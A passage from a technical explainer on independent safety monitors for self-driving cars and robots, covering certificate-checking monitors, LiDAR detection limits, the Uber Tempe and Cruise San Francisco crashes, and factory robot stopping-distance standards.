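3. It discarded points that were too close or outside the lane, and thinned out the rest to about 70.
4. It sent these points to the monitor with a proposal to keep driving ahead.
5. The monitor checked the points and either passed the command or blocked it.

The planner's part took 9.6 milliseconds and the monitor's 0.6. When the planner skipped the thinning, the monitor needed 3.3 milliseconds.

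Checking the evidence is easier than finding it because the monitor doesn't have to distinguish snow from other objects. The planner has to compare each point with its neighbours, whereas the monitor goes through a short list once and compares distances. Jackson and colleagues count 2,162 lines of code on the planner's side, mostly from software libraries, and 32 in the monitor. They shortened the monitor partly by requiring the planner to sort the points first.

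The monitor's small size matters because proving code correct takes a lot of work. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 25 to 30 person-years. Jackson and colleagues proved their 32 lines correct by hand. The proof does not cover the sensors, the brakes or the low-level control software, which still have to work.

### How many points rule out a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 miles per hour in a lane 3.6 metres wide. Richmond gives the stopping distance at that speed as 96 metres, and one possible setting allows gaps of up to 90 centimetres between points at that distance. The monitor projects every point along its beam onto an imaginary screen across the lane, 96 metres ahead. It then checks three things:

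- **Distance:** every point comes from at least 96 metres away.
- **Spread:** the first and last points in each row are within 90 centimetres of the lane's edges, and the rows reach from the bottom of the screen to the top.
- **Density:** neighbouring points in a row are no more than 90 centimetres apart, and the rows are close enough together.

Three points, at 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7 metres from the left edge, can be enough for one row. Anything wider than 0.9 metres on the screen must then block at least one of the three beams.

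Suppose a stationary car is 60 metres ahead. The beams that hit it return points at 60 metres. If the planner includes any of those points, the certificate fails the distance check. If it leaves them all out, the certificate fails the density check because of the gap. If it submits only points from the clear part of the lane, the certificate fails the spread check.

The beams spread apart as they travel, so only smaller objects can fit between them close to the car. With this setting, the widest object that can go undetected is 90 centimetres across at 96 metres, 45 at 48 metres and about 3.5 at 3.7 metres. Chow, Richmond and colleagues point out in an earlier paper, also titled *Certified Control*, that the setting rules out a car at 96 metres but not a motorcycle. Ruling out everything wider than 30 centimetres at that distance would take 11 points in each row instead of three.

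The planner cannot add rows in the same way, because the LiDAR scans at fixed heights. The race car's unit had only 16 rows. If neighbouring rows are 2 degrees apart, they are 3.4 metres apart at 96 metres, and a whole car could fit between them. Even at short range, a parking barrier can lie between two rows. The LiDAR can also easily miss metal poles, or a shape like a staircase whose steps fall between the beams.

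The argument about height also contains a small error. Points in a row may lie slightly above or below the row's stated height. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the tallest obstacle that can go undetected equals the largest permitted row spacing plus the permitted deviation. With a spacing of 20 centimetres and a deviation of 2, that gives 22. But the upper row's points may be 2 centimetres too high while the lower row's are 2 centimetres too low, so an obstacle 24 centimetres tall could go undetected. The error is easy to correct, but the proof of the code did not reveal it because the mistake is not in the code. The researchers also used an automated prover, but only on a statement about points along a single line, which does not cover two rows combined.

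### Tests on a race car and recorded drives

To imitate snow, the researchers dropped paper confetti in front of the race car. The planner filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. The researchers then made the planner filter too aggressively, so it also removed plastic cables standing in for fallen branches. The monitor rejected that certificate because the missing points left a gap. The tests demonstrate one correct acceptance and one correct refusal, but the researchers report no error rates.

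Chow and colleagues also tried certificates for lane lines, which are harder to check. The planner submits a camera image and the lines it has found. The monitor tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then whether they match bright edges in the image. They ran this monitor on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It caught several wrong lane lines, though openpilot corrected each mistake on its own within a few seconds. Each certificate was about 45 kilobytes. The monitor took 0.18 seconds on average to check one, which the researchers consider too slow for a production car.

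The lane monitor also rejected good lane lines. In some recordings, cars queuing at a traffic light hid the markings, and in another the paint was too faded. Chow and colleagues argue that certificates only expose how weak the evidence is, and that self-driving cars may need better road markings. That is a fair defence of the method, but a car that brakes wherever the paint has worn off would not be very useful.

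The lane monitor could also accept a false line, because an image doesn't show whether a line is on the ground. Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking, and the researchers think such a reflection led a Tesla on Autopilot to steer towards a barrier. The monitor rejected the lines they inferred from an image of that incident, but other reflections might pass both tests. They therefore added LiDAR points to the certificate to show that the lines lie on the road surface. When they raised one of two tape lines off the floor of their test area, the new check rejected it.

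This check needs to know where the ground is. In the first version, the monitor accepted the planner's answer without checking it. Richmond later required the planner to prove its answer too, using points from the LiDAR's lowest row and a dense patch of points elsewhere on the ground. Finding the ground and building this proof took the planner more than 20 seconds in some runs, while checking the proof took the monitor about a millisecond. So far, the method works only on flat ground.

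### What stops a false certificate

A planner that chooses the evidence could also fabricate it. In Richmond's design, the LiDAR prevents this by signing each point. It attaches the time and a code calculated from the point, the time and a secret key stored only in the LiDAR and the monitor. If the planner changes a point, the code no longer matches. Signing and checking 100 points this way took 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 506 milliseconds for RSA, a widely used public-key method. Richmond tested the signatures with a simulated sensor, and the race car ran without them.

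The timestamp stops the planner from reusing old points, as long as the monitor accepts only very recent ones. If the monitor accepted points up to half a second old, the planner could submit points recorded just before a pedestrian stepped into the road.

Signatures protect only the sensor's measurements, but Jackson and colleagues also list the lane's edges, the stopping distance and the largest permitted gaps among the certificate's parameters. If the planner could set these, it could enter a stopping distance of 5 metres when the car needs 96. On the race car, Richmond prevented this by fixing the lane size and the minimum distance in advance, but those values suit only one speed. In a real car, the monitor would have to calculate the stopping distance from a trusted speed measurement. The theorem of Wan and colleagues likewise fails if the planner can add actions to the permitted set.

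The lane certificate has a less obvious gap of this kind. The planner supplies the formula that converts its map of the lane into positions in the camera image. Lines drawn a metre too far left on the map would pass both tests if the formula contained the opposite error. Chow and colleagues first used a fixed formula in the monitor, but it worked less well on bends and when the camera angle changed.

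The planner and the monitor also share a LiDAR, and a signature on a false reading is still valid. To reduce this dependence, Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own sensor. The certificate would then specify where to look, and the monitor would take the readings itself, so they would not need signatures.

### What the points cannot show

Each LiDAR point is evidence that one straight line was clear at one moment. Different obstacles can defeat this evidence in different ways.

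A very dark surface may absorb the LiDAR beam, so no point comes back. This leaves a gap in the certificate, and if the gap is wide enough, the monitor does not let the car continue. This is the safer error, but it depends on the LiDAR reporting a lost beam as missing rather than as a very distant point.

Glass is more dangerous because a beam can pass through it, hit a wall behind it and return a genuine point that appears to show a clear lane. A mirror can have a similar effect by sending the beam elsewhere. Richmond's signatures do not protect against someone who puts reflective surfaces on the road.

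Moving objects are a problem because the monitor keeps no record of earlier scans. An oncoming car 100 metres away passes the 96-metre check, even though both cars need room to stop. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb is outside the lane and so does not appear in the certificate. The same check is too strict for a car ahead that is moving away, since it requires the full stopping distance even in steady traffic. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding distance rules like Mobileye's to the certificates. The planner would then have to prove how fast other vehicles are moving, which takes evidence from several scans.

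On an open motorway, the planner may also have too few points to prove that a clear lane is clear. The monitor needs reflections from beyond the stopping distance, but many beams may hit nothing within the sensor's range. Indoors, where Richmond recorded some of the test scans, walls reflect the beams.

The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it stops for both. And it stops whenever a bug prevents the planner from producing a good certificate, even if the action is safe.

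Jackson and colleagues see a more fundamental limit in their assumption that a logical argument can justify the planner's decisions. A single network that turns images into steering provides no such argument. This may matter less for the LiDAR certificate than they suggest, because a separate program could select the points after the network has chosen an action. The monitor's check would not depend on which program selected them.

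### A separate obstacle detector

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead kept perception in the monitor and simplified it. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* surveys four fatal crashes for which investigation reports were available. In each, the driving software had either failed to detect the obstacle or ignored it. They argue that avoiding a collision does not require knowing what an obstacle is. The monitor also does not need to see a vehicle completely hidden behind a wall, because a car that avoids the wall avoids the vehicle too.

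Engineers need a firm limit on how much the monitor can overestimate the distance to an obstacle, because an overestimate could make the car brake too late and hit it. An underestimate doesn't create this risk because it makes the car brake early.

The team, which includes Lui Sha of the Simplex architecture, analysed an existing LiDAR algorithm called Depth Clustering. It uses geometry to separate obstacles from flat ground and involves no machine learning. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, put it in a safety layer beside a complete self-driving system, an arrangement they also call Synergistic Redundancy. For the LiDAR in their simulator, the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

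y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034,

with both in metres. The back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, is therefore certain to be detected within 21.2 metres. The car must be able to stop in that distance, which limits its speed. With braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, a 0.1-metre margin and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. For a box 0.4 metres high, the same calculation gives 47 kilometres per hour.

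The assumed delay is optimistic, because the safety layer's calculations took up to 48 milliseconds and brakes also need time to respond. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit for the saloon car falls to 15.7 metres per second.

The guarantee also has three conditions. The obstacle must be wide enough that it can't fit between neighbouring beams. It must be farther away than the point where the lowest beam meets the ground, which was 6.7 metres away for one real sensor. The car therefore needs other sensors for closer objects. And each beam must return from the first obstacle it meets, which fog, dust or smoke can prevent. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues would cut the maximum speed to a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog.

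The researchers tested the design in a simulator with Apollo, Baidu's driving software, as the planner. A stationary vehicle blocked the road 10 to 100 metres ahead, and the car started at 5 to 40 metres per second. They ran each version of the system 800 times. In one version, they made the safety layer treat the obstacle as one that Apollo had missed. At starting speeds up to 17.71 metres per second, the results matched those of a car that braked from the start, which is the best that braking can achieve. At higher speeds the guarantee no longer applied, though the car still stopped safely in some runs.

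The safety layer brakes only if the planner has failed to detect an obstacle in the vehicle's path. If the planner detects the obstacle and drives into it anyway, the safety layer does nothing. Bansal and colleagues designed it this way because hitting a deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and their monitor cannot determine which is worse. The safety layer therefore protects against one kind of perception failure, and other monitors have to catch bad planning.

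The two designs therefore respond differently to the same events:

| Event | Certified Control with LiDAR points | Synergistic Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Planner overlooks a stationary car | Refuses to continue if the car leaves a large enough gap | Brakes if the car is within the detection limit |
| Planner detects the car but drives at it | Refuses to continue | Does not intervene |
| A dark surface absorbs the beams | Refuses to continue if the gap is large enough | May miss the obstacle |
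| Snow reflects the beams | Continues if the planner filters the snow correctly | May brake for the snow |

The last two rows follow from what each monitor treats as evidence. Certified Control needs proof that the lane is clear, so it stops the car when data is missing. Depth Clustering needs reflections from an obstacle, so it can miss an obstacle if that data is missing. Bansal and colleagues regard false detections as a loss of performance rather than a danger, but a car that brakes hard because it mistakes snow for an obstacle can be hit from behind.

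### Later designs

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the detection limit to air taxis. It uses a more cautious rule, under which detection is certain only if two consecutive LiDAR points return from the obstacle.

Few later systems seem to have adopted certificates made from sensor data. *Planning to Stop* (2026) cites Certified Control and likewise separates proposing from checking, for robots that have to stop at a goal. Its certificate covers a finite motion plan, which the robot can safely abandon by emergency braking. The guarantee holds on a real robot only if the estimated boundaries around the robot and obstacles are valid and the controller follows the certified plan.

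Other researchers accept a monitor that learns from data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests one designed to recognise when a car's perception is unreliable. It measures how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains and how often the monitor makes perception unavailable. These measurements show how well the monitor worked on the test data but, unlike the limit for Depth Clustering, they don't establish which obstacles it will always detect.

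## Two crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off an independent braking system and relied on a human to watch the road. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while performing a safety manoeuvre meant to get it out of traffic after a collision.

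### Tempe: from detection to impact

The test car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (mph), or 20 metres per second, on a dry road with street lighting. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, and its sensors tracked her until the end. This is how the software interpreted what they detected:

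| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
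| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, which would have shown that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road.

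Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software was not programmed to expect initially that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might cross. It could predict a crossing only after tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

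At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

### A one-second wait before braking

Uber's software limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and let braking increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated this as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second it could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the wait began.

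If the danger remained after the wait, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only when this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber told investigators that it had added the wait because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

In Tempe, the wait ended and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

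Uber defined an emergency as starting only when the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. By then the car was outside its fallback's recoverable set, and a collision could be avoided only if the alarm was false, the car found a new path, the pedestrian moved differently or the operator intervened. From 44 mph, the car needed about 41 metres to stop within Uber's limits, but about 21 metres with the full braking that police measured on that road. Between those two distances, full braking could have prevented the crash, but the software was not allowed to use it.

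Removing only the wait would not have helped much. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once within both limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the braking took up to 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. If it had braked fully after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 14 mph.

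### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with City Safety, a system that warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. It could recognise pedestrians and cyclists using its own radar, camera and software, which made it a plausible independent monitor. However, it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake controller also had no way to prioritize their commands if both systems tried to brake.

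After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, with 20 variations in the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver had not reacted, the car would have missed her in 17 of the variations, because slowing down would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

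Volvo was assessing its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. According to NTSB, City Safety's pedestrian function works up to 43 mph and reduces speed by at most 28 mph, or 30 mph for a cyclist. The Tempe car was travelling at slightly more than 43 mph, so even a 30 mph reduction would have left it moving at 13 mph or more. This does not fit the results for the three simulated collisions. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a more independent test on a closed course, using the same model of car and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. City Safety would therefore very likely have made the Tempe impact less severe, but it is less certain that it would have prevented it.

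### The operator as the last monitor

With City Safety off and Uber's own emergency braking restricted, the operator was the main protection. Uber required her to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted about five. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

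The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It cited research showing that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. A human monitor can therefore catch a smaller share of failures as the planner improves, even if the planner creates no new kinds of hazard.

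Uber had made this problem worse. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In about the ten months before the crash, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

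### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later, in December 2018. By then it had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. These changes removed the two technical obstacles to keeping City Safety on while Uber's software drove.

Uber also removed the one-second wait, let the software brake hard even when that could only reduce the impact speed, and let the braking build up four times as fast. By the same calculation as before, and assuming the same maximum braking, braking without the wait would then have reduced the impact speed in Tempe to a little over 20 mph.

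The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

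Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the wait. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence of how often the car would brake needlessly at 45 mph.

### What a monitor in Tempe would have had to do

City Safety could not act as a monitor because it could not override Uber's commands. Uber's emergency logic could override them, but it relied on the same classifications and predictions as the planner and intervened too late. The operator could also override them and could have seen the pedestrian, but she was not watching the road.

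A monitor that met all seven conditions could have used the rule of braking fully for anything solid in the lane within stopping distance. It would have needed the object's position and the car's speed from sensors and software that did not depend on the planner's classifications, but it would not have needed to know that the object was a person.

When the pedestrian was first partly in the lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 28 metres from the point of impact. With full braking after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it would have stopped in about 25 metres. A delay of 0.4 seconds would have used up the remaining 3 metres. A monitor that also measured her movement towards the lane could have started braking earlier, but it would then have had to predict which people near the road were about to enter it.

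This calculation assumes that a simple detector would have picked out a person with a bicycle at that distance at night. It is also unclear how often such a monitor would have braked for harmless objects at 45 mph. If it had done so often, Uber might have switched it off too.

### San Francisco: the collision

The San Francisco car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody inside. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mainly about what the company had told regulators. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He warns that Cruise commissioned both and that parts of Exponent's are heavily redacted, so readers should expect them to present the company as favourably as possible.

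The robotaxi and a Nissan in the lane to its left had been waiting at a red light. They set off when it turned green, and the pedestrian then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

- **7.9 seconds before:** She enters the crosswalk. While she crosses the robotaxi's lane, it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicts that she will be gone when it arrives.
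- **4.7 seconds before:** She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way.
- **2.9 seconds before:** The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph.
- **0.78 seconds before:** She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it.
- **0.25 seconds before:** The software commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph.
- **Impact:** The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel runs over her 0.23 seconds later.
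- **1.78 seconds after:** The robotaxi stops with her underneath.
- **1.83 seconds after:** It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph.
- **8.8 seconds after:** It stops for good.

The Nissan's driver caused the first collision and fled. But according to Koopman, Exponent found that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had begun braking when she entered its lane, even with its braking delay. The robotaxi had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that the two might collide.

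According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. But Koopman quotes Exponent as saying that one contributing factor was the robotaxi's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might re-enter its lane. The robotaxi could hardly have predicted where the Nissan would throw her, but it could have slowed down when it detected her standing in traffic in the next lane.

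### Why the robotaxi moved again

After the impact, the robotaxi's software had to classify the collision from what the sensors had tracked just before contact, when the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its LiDAR. The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was a big enough deal to fix the cars* quotes Exponent's finding that only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view of the LiDAR sensors used for this. The software classified the collision as a side impact.

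Moving out of traffic can be sensible after a minor side impact. Here the software started the pull-over a twentieth of a second after the car had stopped. An error in its map also contributed to the decision to move. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

A much simpler signal, wheel slip, ended the manoeuvre. The left front wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software registered the slip as a fault and slowed the car to a stop without recognising that anyone was there. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). But the wheel only began to spin 3.8 seconds after impact, and the car took another five seconds to stop.

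Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that in SAE J3016, the industry document that defines levels of driving automation, this means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible or that the car can reach that condition safely. The numbered argument requires a fallback that reliably keeps the safety rule. Pulling over didn't meet that requirement, because the software allowed the manoeuvre to start without knowing where the pedestrian was.

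In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes the company as saying that after some collisions, the car could try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The company acknowledged this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path.

### Stopping, pulling over and handing over

These fallbacks are sometimes treated as interchangeable, but each depends on different facts:

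| Fallback | What must be known | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | The brakes work, the place is safe to stop in, and traffic behind can react | Another vehicle hits the car, or it blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | Nobody is under, touching or about to enter the car's path, the route is clear, and the wheels and steering work | The car hits or drags someone |
| Hand over to a human | The human is attentive, can see what matters and has time to act, and the car is safe until then | Nobody acts in time, or the human makes a mistake |

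Stopping needs the least information about people nearby, but its safety still depends on where the car stops. In May 2026, Waymo suspended its service in several southern US cities after videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. It is unclear whether the software commanded the stops, but floodwater would be a poor place for a fallback stop.

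Handing control to a human failed in both crashes because there was too little time. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. In San Francisco, remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Even with plenty of time, a human can make things worse. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows* (2026) describes an incident in Austin that January. The safety monitor in a Tesla robotaxi asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took control while the car was stationary and drove it into a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

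Official findings from 2025 and 2026 about fallback behaviour are hard to find. A federal investigation announced in May 2026 concerns how well cars made by Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber, drive, but it also bears on human monitors. The Dallas Observer reports that Avride's cars had 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin within about five months, all while a human was monitoring the car. The crashes show that human monitors miss some dangers, but not how many crashes they prevented.

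### What a monitor in San Francisco would have had to do

Before the impact, a monitor would have had to brake as soon as something solid entered the lane, as in Tempe. Braking at 8 metres per second squared from 18.4 mph, the robotaxi would have needed 4.2 of the available 6.5 metres to stop, leaving less than 0.3 seconds for detection and brake delay.

Preventing the dragging would have been much easier, because the car was already stationary. The delivery robot's rule, never to move while a person is within half a metre, would have been enough if the monitor had allowed for a person it could no longer detect. The software had last classified the pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before impact, when she was about 2.5 metres ahead of the car. After that, she could have been underneath it. A monitor that permits only actions that are safe in every situation consistent with its sensor readings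 would therefore have kept the brakes on.

Such a monitor must detect that a collision has occurred and track whether anyone has confirmed where the people nearby are, but it does not need to recognise legs in a camera image. It must also be able to stop the car from pulling over, so it has to check the fallback's commands as well as the planner's. It could release the brakes once a remote operator with a view all around the car, or someone at the scene, had confirmed that nobody was underneath. The rescuers who arrived eight minutes after the crash asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was.

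Koopman argues that any detected collision justifies a brief wait for remote assistance, and that Cruise probably removed its human safety drivers too early. An attentive person in the car would very likely have stopped the dragging, since the impact was obvious and the car then moved for about seven seconds. Judging by the Tempe crash, that person would have been less likely to prevent the first impact.

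It is unclear how much less severe the pedestrian's injuries would have been if the robotaxi had stayed still, because the Nissan had already hit her and the robotaxi had run her over. The rule's drawbacks are also uncertain. The city was pressing Cruise because its cars had blocked streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this pressure encouraged the design that moved the car so quickly. If the collision sensors also reacted to potholes and kerbs, a monitor that held the car after every alert could cause many more blockages, unless remote staff could release it within seconds.

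## Factory, mobile and humanoid robots

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is easier to stop safely than a car. The arm can stay stopped for hours without hurting anyone, while a car that stops in traffic or pulls over can cause a second accident. Factory engineers have therefore used separate stopping systems for decades, long before anyone wanted to control an arm with a neural network.

The usual equipment is a LiDAR scanner, which sweeps a beam around the arm just above the floor, and a safety controller, a small computer that runs only protective functions. Engineers define two zones around the arm. When someone enters the outer zone, the safety controller limits the arm's speed. When someone enters the inner zone, the controller brakes the arm and then cuts power to the motors, and mechanical brakes hold the joints in place. The planner is the program that moves the arm, and the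 scanner and safety controller work the same way whatever the planner does.

### How often the monitor may fail

ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems in machines, grades protective functions by performance level. The level depends mainly on how often the function fails dangerously, meaning that it would not work if someone needed it:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one failure per |
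|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 hours |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 hours |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 330,000 hours |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million hours |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million hours |

At the weaker end of level d, an arm that works 2,000 hours a year would have about one dangerous failure every 500 years. A thousand such arms running day and night would have about nine a year. A failure would injure someone only if they walked up to the arm before anybody discovered the failure.

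These rates describe parts that wear out or break at random, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. They do not measure the probability of a design mistake, which was the main concern at Sizewell B. For software, ISO 13849 prescribes a careful development process instead of a failure rate. The rates also exclude cases where a working scanner cannot detect a person, such as someone who climbs over its beam.

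ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. ISO (2025) published the third edition of the first part in February 2025. The 2011 edition generally required level d and a design in which no single fault disables the protection. The new edition sets out the required safety functions and their levels more explicitly. It allows lower levels for small, slow robots that can exert little force, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an intruder could affect safety. The second part now includes the rules for people and robots sharing a space, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the new edition of the first part doesn't apply to robots in places open to the public or to robots made before it was published.

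### The distance at which an arm must stop

One of the methods for shared spaces is speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm must come to rest before an approaching person can reach it. If the arm brakes at a constant rate, the required distance is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + v_r t_s/2 + C.

The symbols mean:

- v_h is the person's speed towards the arm.
- v_r is the arm's speed towards the person.
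- t_r is the reaction time, before the arm begins to brake.
- t_s is the time the arm takes to stop after that.
- C is an allowance for measurement errors and for how far a person can intrude before the sensor detects them.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption in safety calculations for machines. The arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, and the allowance is 0.2 metres. In the 0.4 seconds before the arm stops, the person covers 0.64 metres. The arm moves 0.10 metres while the system reacts and 0.15 metres while it brakes. The distance is therefore 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

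This is the calculation for the robot driving at a wall, except that the wall is now walking towards the robot. The person accounts for more than half of the distance, so faster braking helps mostly by giving the person less time to walk. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.09 m |
| Arm limited to 0.5 m/s, same braking rate | 0.69 m |
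| Arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop | 1.51 m |
| Arm may accelerate at 5 m/s² during the reaction time | 1.54 m |
| Person runs at 3.2 m/s | 1.73 m |
| Allowance is 0.85 m | 1.74 m |

The outer zone is useful because an arm that has already slowed down can keep working with a person much closer to it, as the second row shows. The last row is typical of a scanner at ankle height, because a person who leans forward can put a hand most of a metre ahead of their feet. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, adds at least 0.85 metres for this reach.

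As with the delivery robot, a person can still walk up and touch the arm, but only once it has stopped.

### What a learned planner changes

The formula doesn't depend on the arm's program, so if the factory replaces a fixed program with a neural network, the distance is still 1.09 metres, provided that the formula's inputs are still correct. With a fixed program, an engineer can run the arm through its one path and measure how long it takes to stop at the worst point. A network may stretch the arm out fully at top speed with a heavy part in the gripper, a combination that nobody measured. The engineer then has to use the longest stopping time for any position and load, or make the safety controller prevent the worst combinations.

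The safety controller must also enforce the speed limit of 1 metre per second, just as the delivery robot's motors had to enforce its top speed. The network's computer must not be able to redraw the zones or restart the arm after a stop, because either ability would let it bypass the monitor.

With these precautions, changing the planner matters much less than it did for the monitored car in CARLA. A factory scanner stops the arm for anything in the zone, and its ability to detect a leg depends little on what the arm is doing. An exception is a network that puts down crates where they hide part of the floor from the scanner, which could create a blind spot that the engineers did not plan for.

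### Hazards that distance does not cover

A robot arm with a fixed program handles a known set of parts, so engineers can examine them beforehand. A learned planner may choose which object to pick up, how to grip it and where to release it. These choices create hazards that have little to do with how close the arm is to a person.

For example, if the safety system measures distance from the gripper and the arm is holding a metal bar that sticks out 0.8 metres towards a person, someone 1.09 metres from the gripper is only 0.29 metres from the end of the bar. Engineers can correct for this by assuming the arm always holds the longest object it is allowed to carry, but then something has to prevent the planner from making the arm pick up a longer one.

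A dropped load can hurt someone even if the distance rule works. Suppose the arm has stopped because a worker is standing next to it, and it is holding a 5-kilogram casting a metre above the floor. The safety controller has cut the power to the arm, but the planner can still open the gripper. If it does, the casting lands on the worker's foot at about 4.4 metres per second. Preventing this requires a rule about the gripper, such as keeping it closed while anyone is inside the zone, but that rule would keep the worker's hand trapped if the gripper had closed on it.

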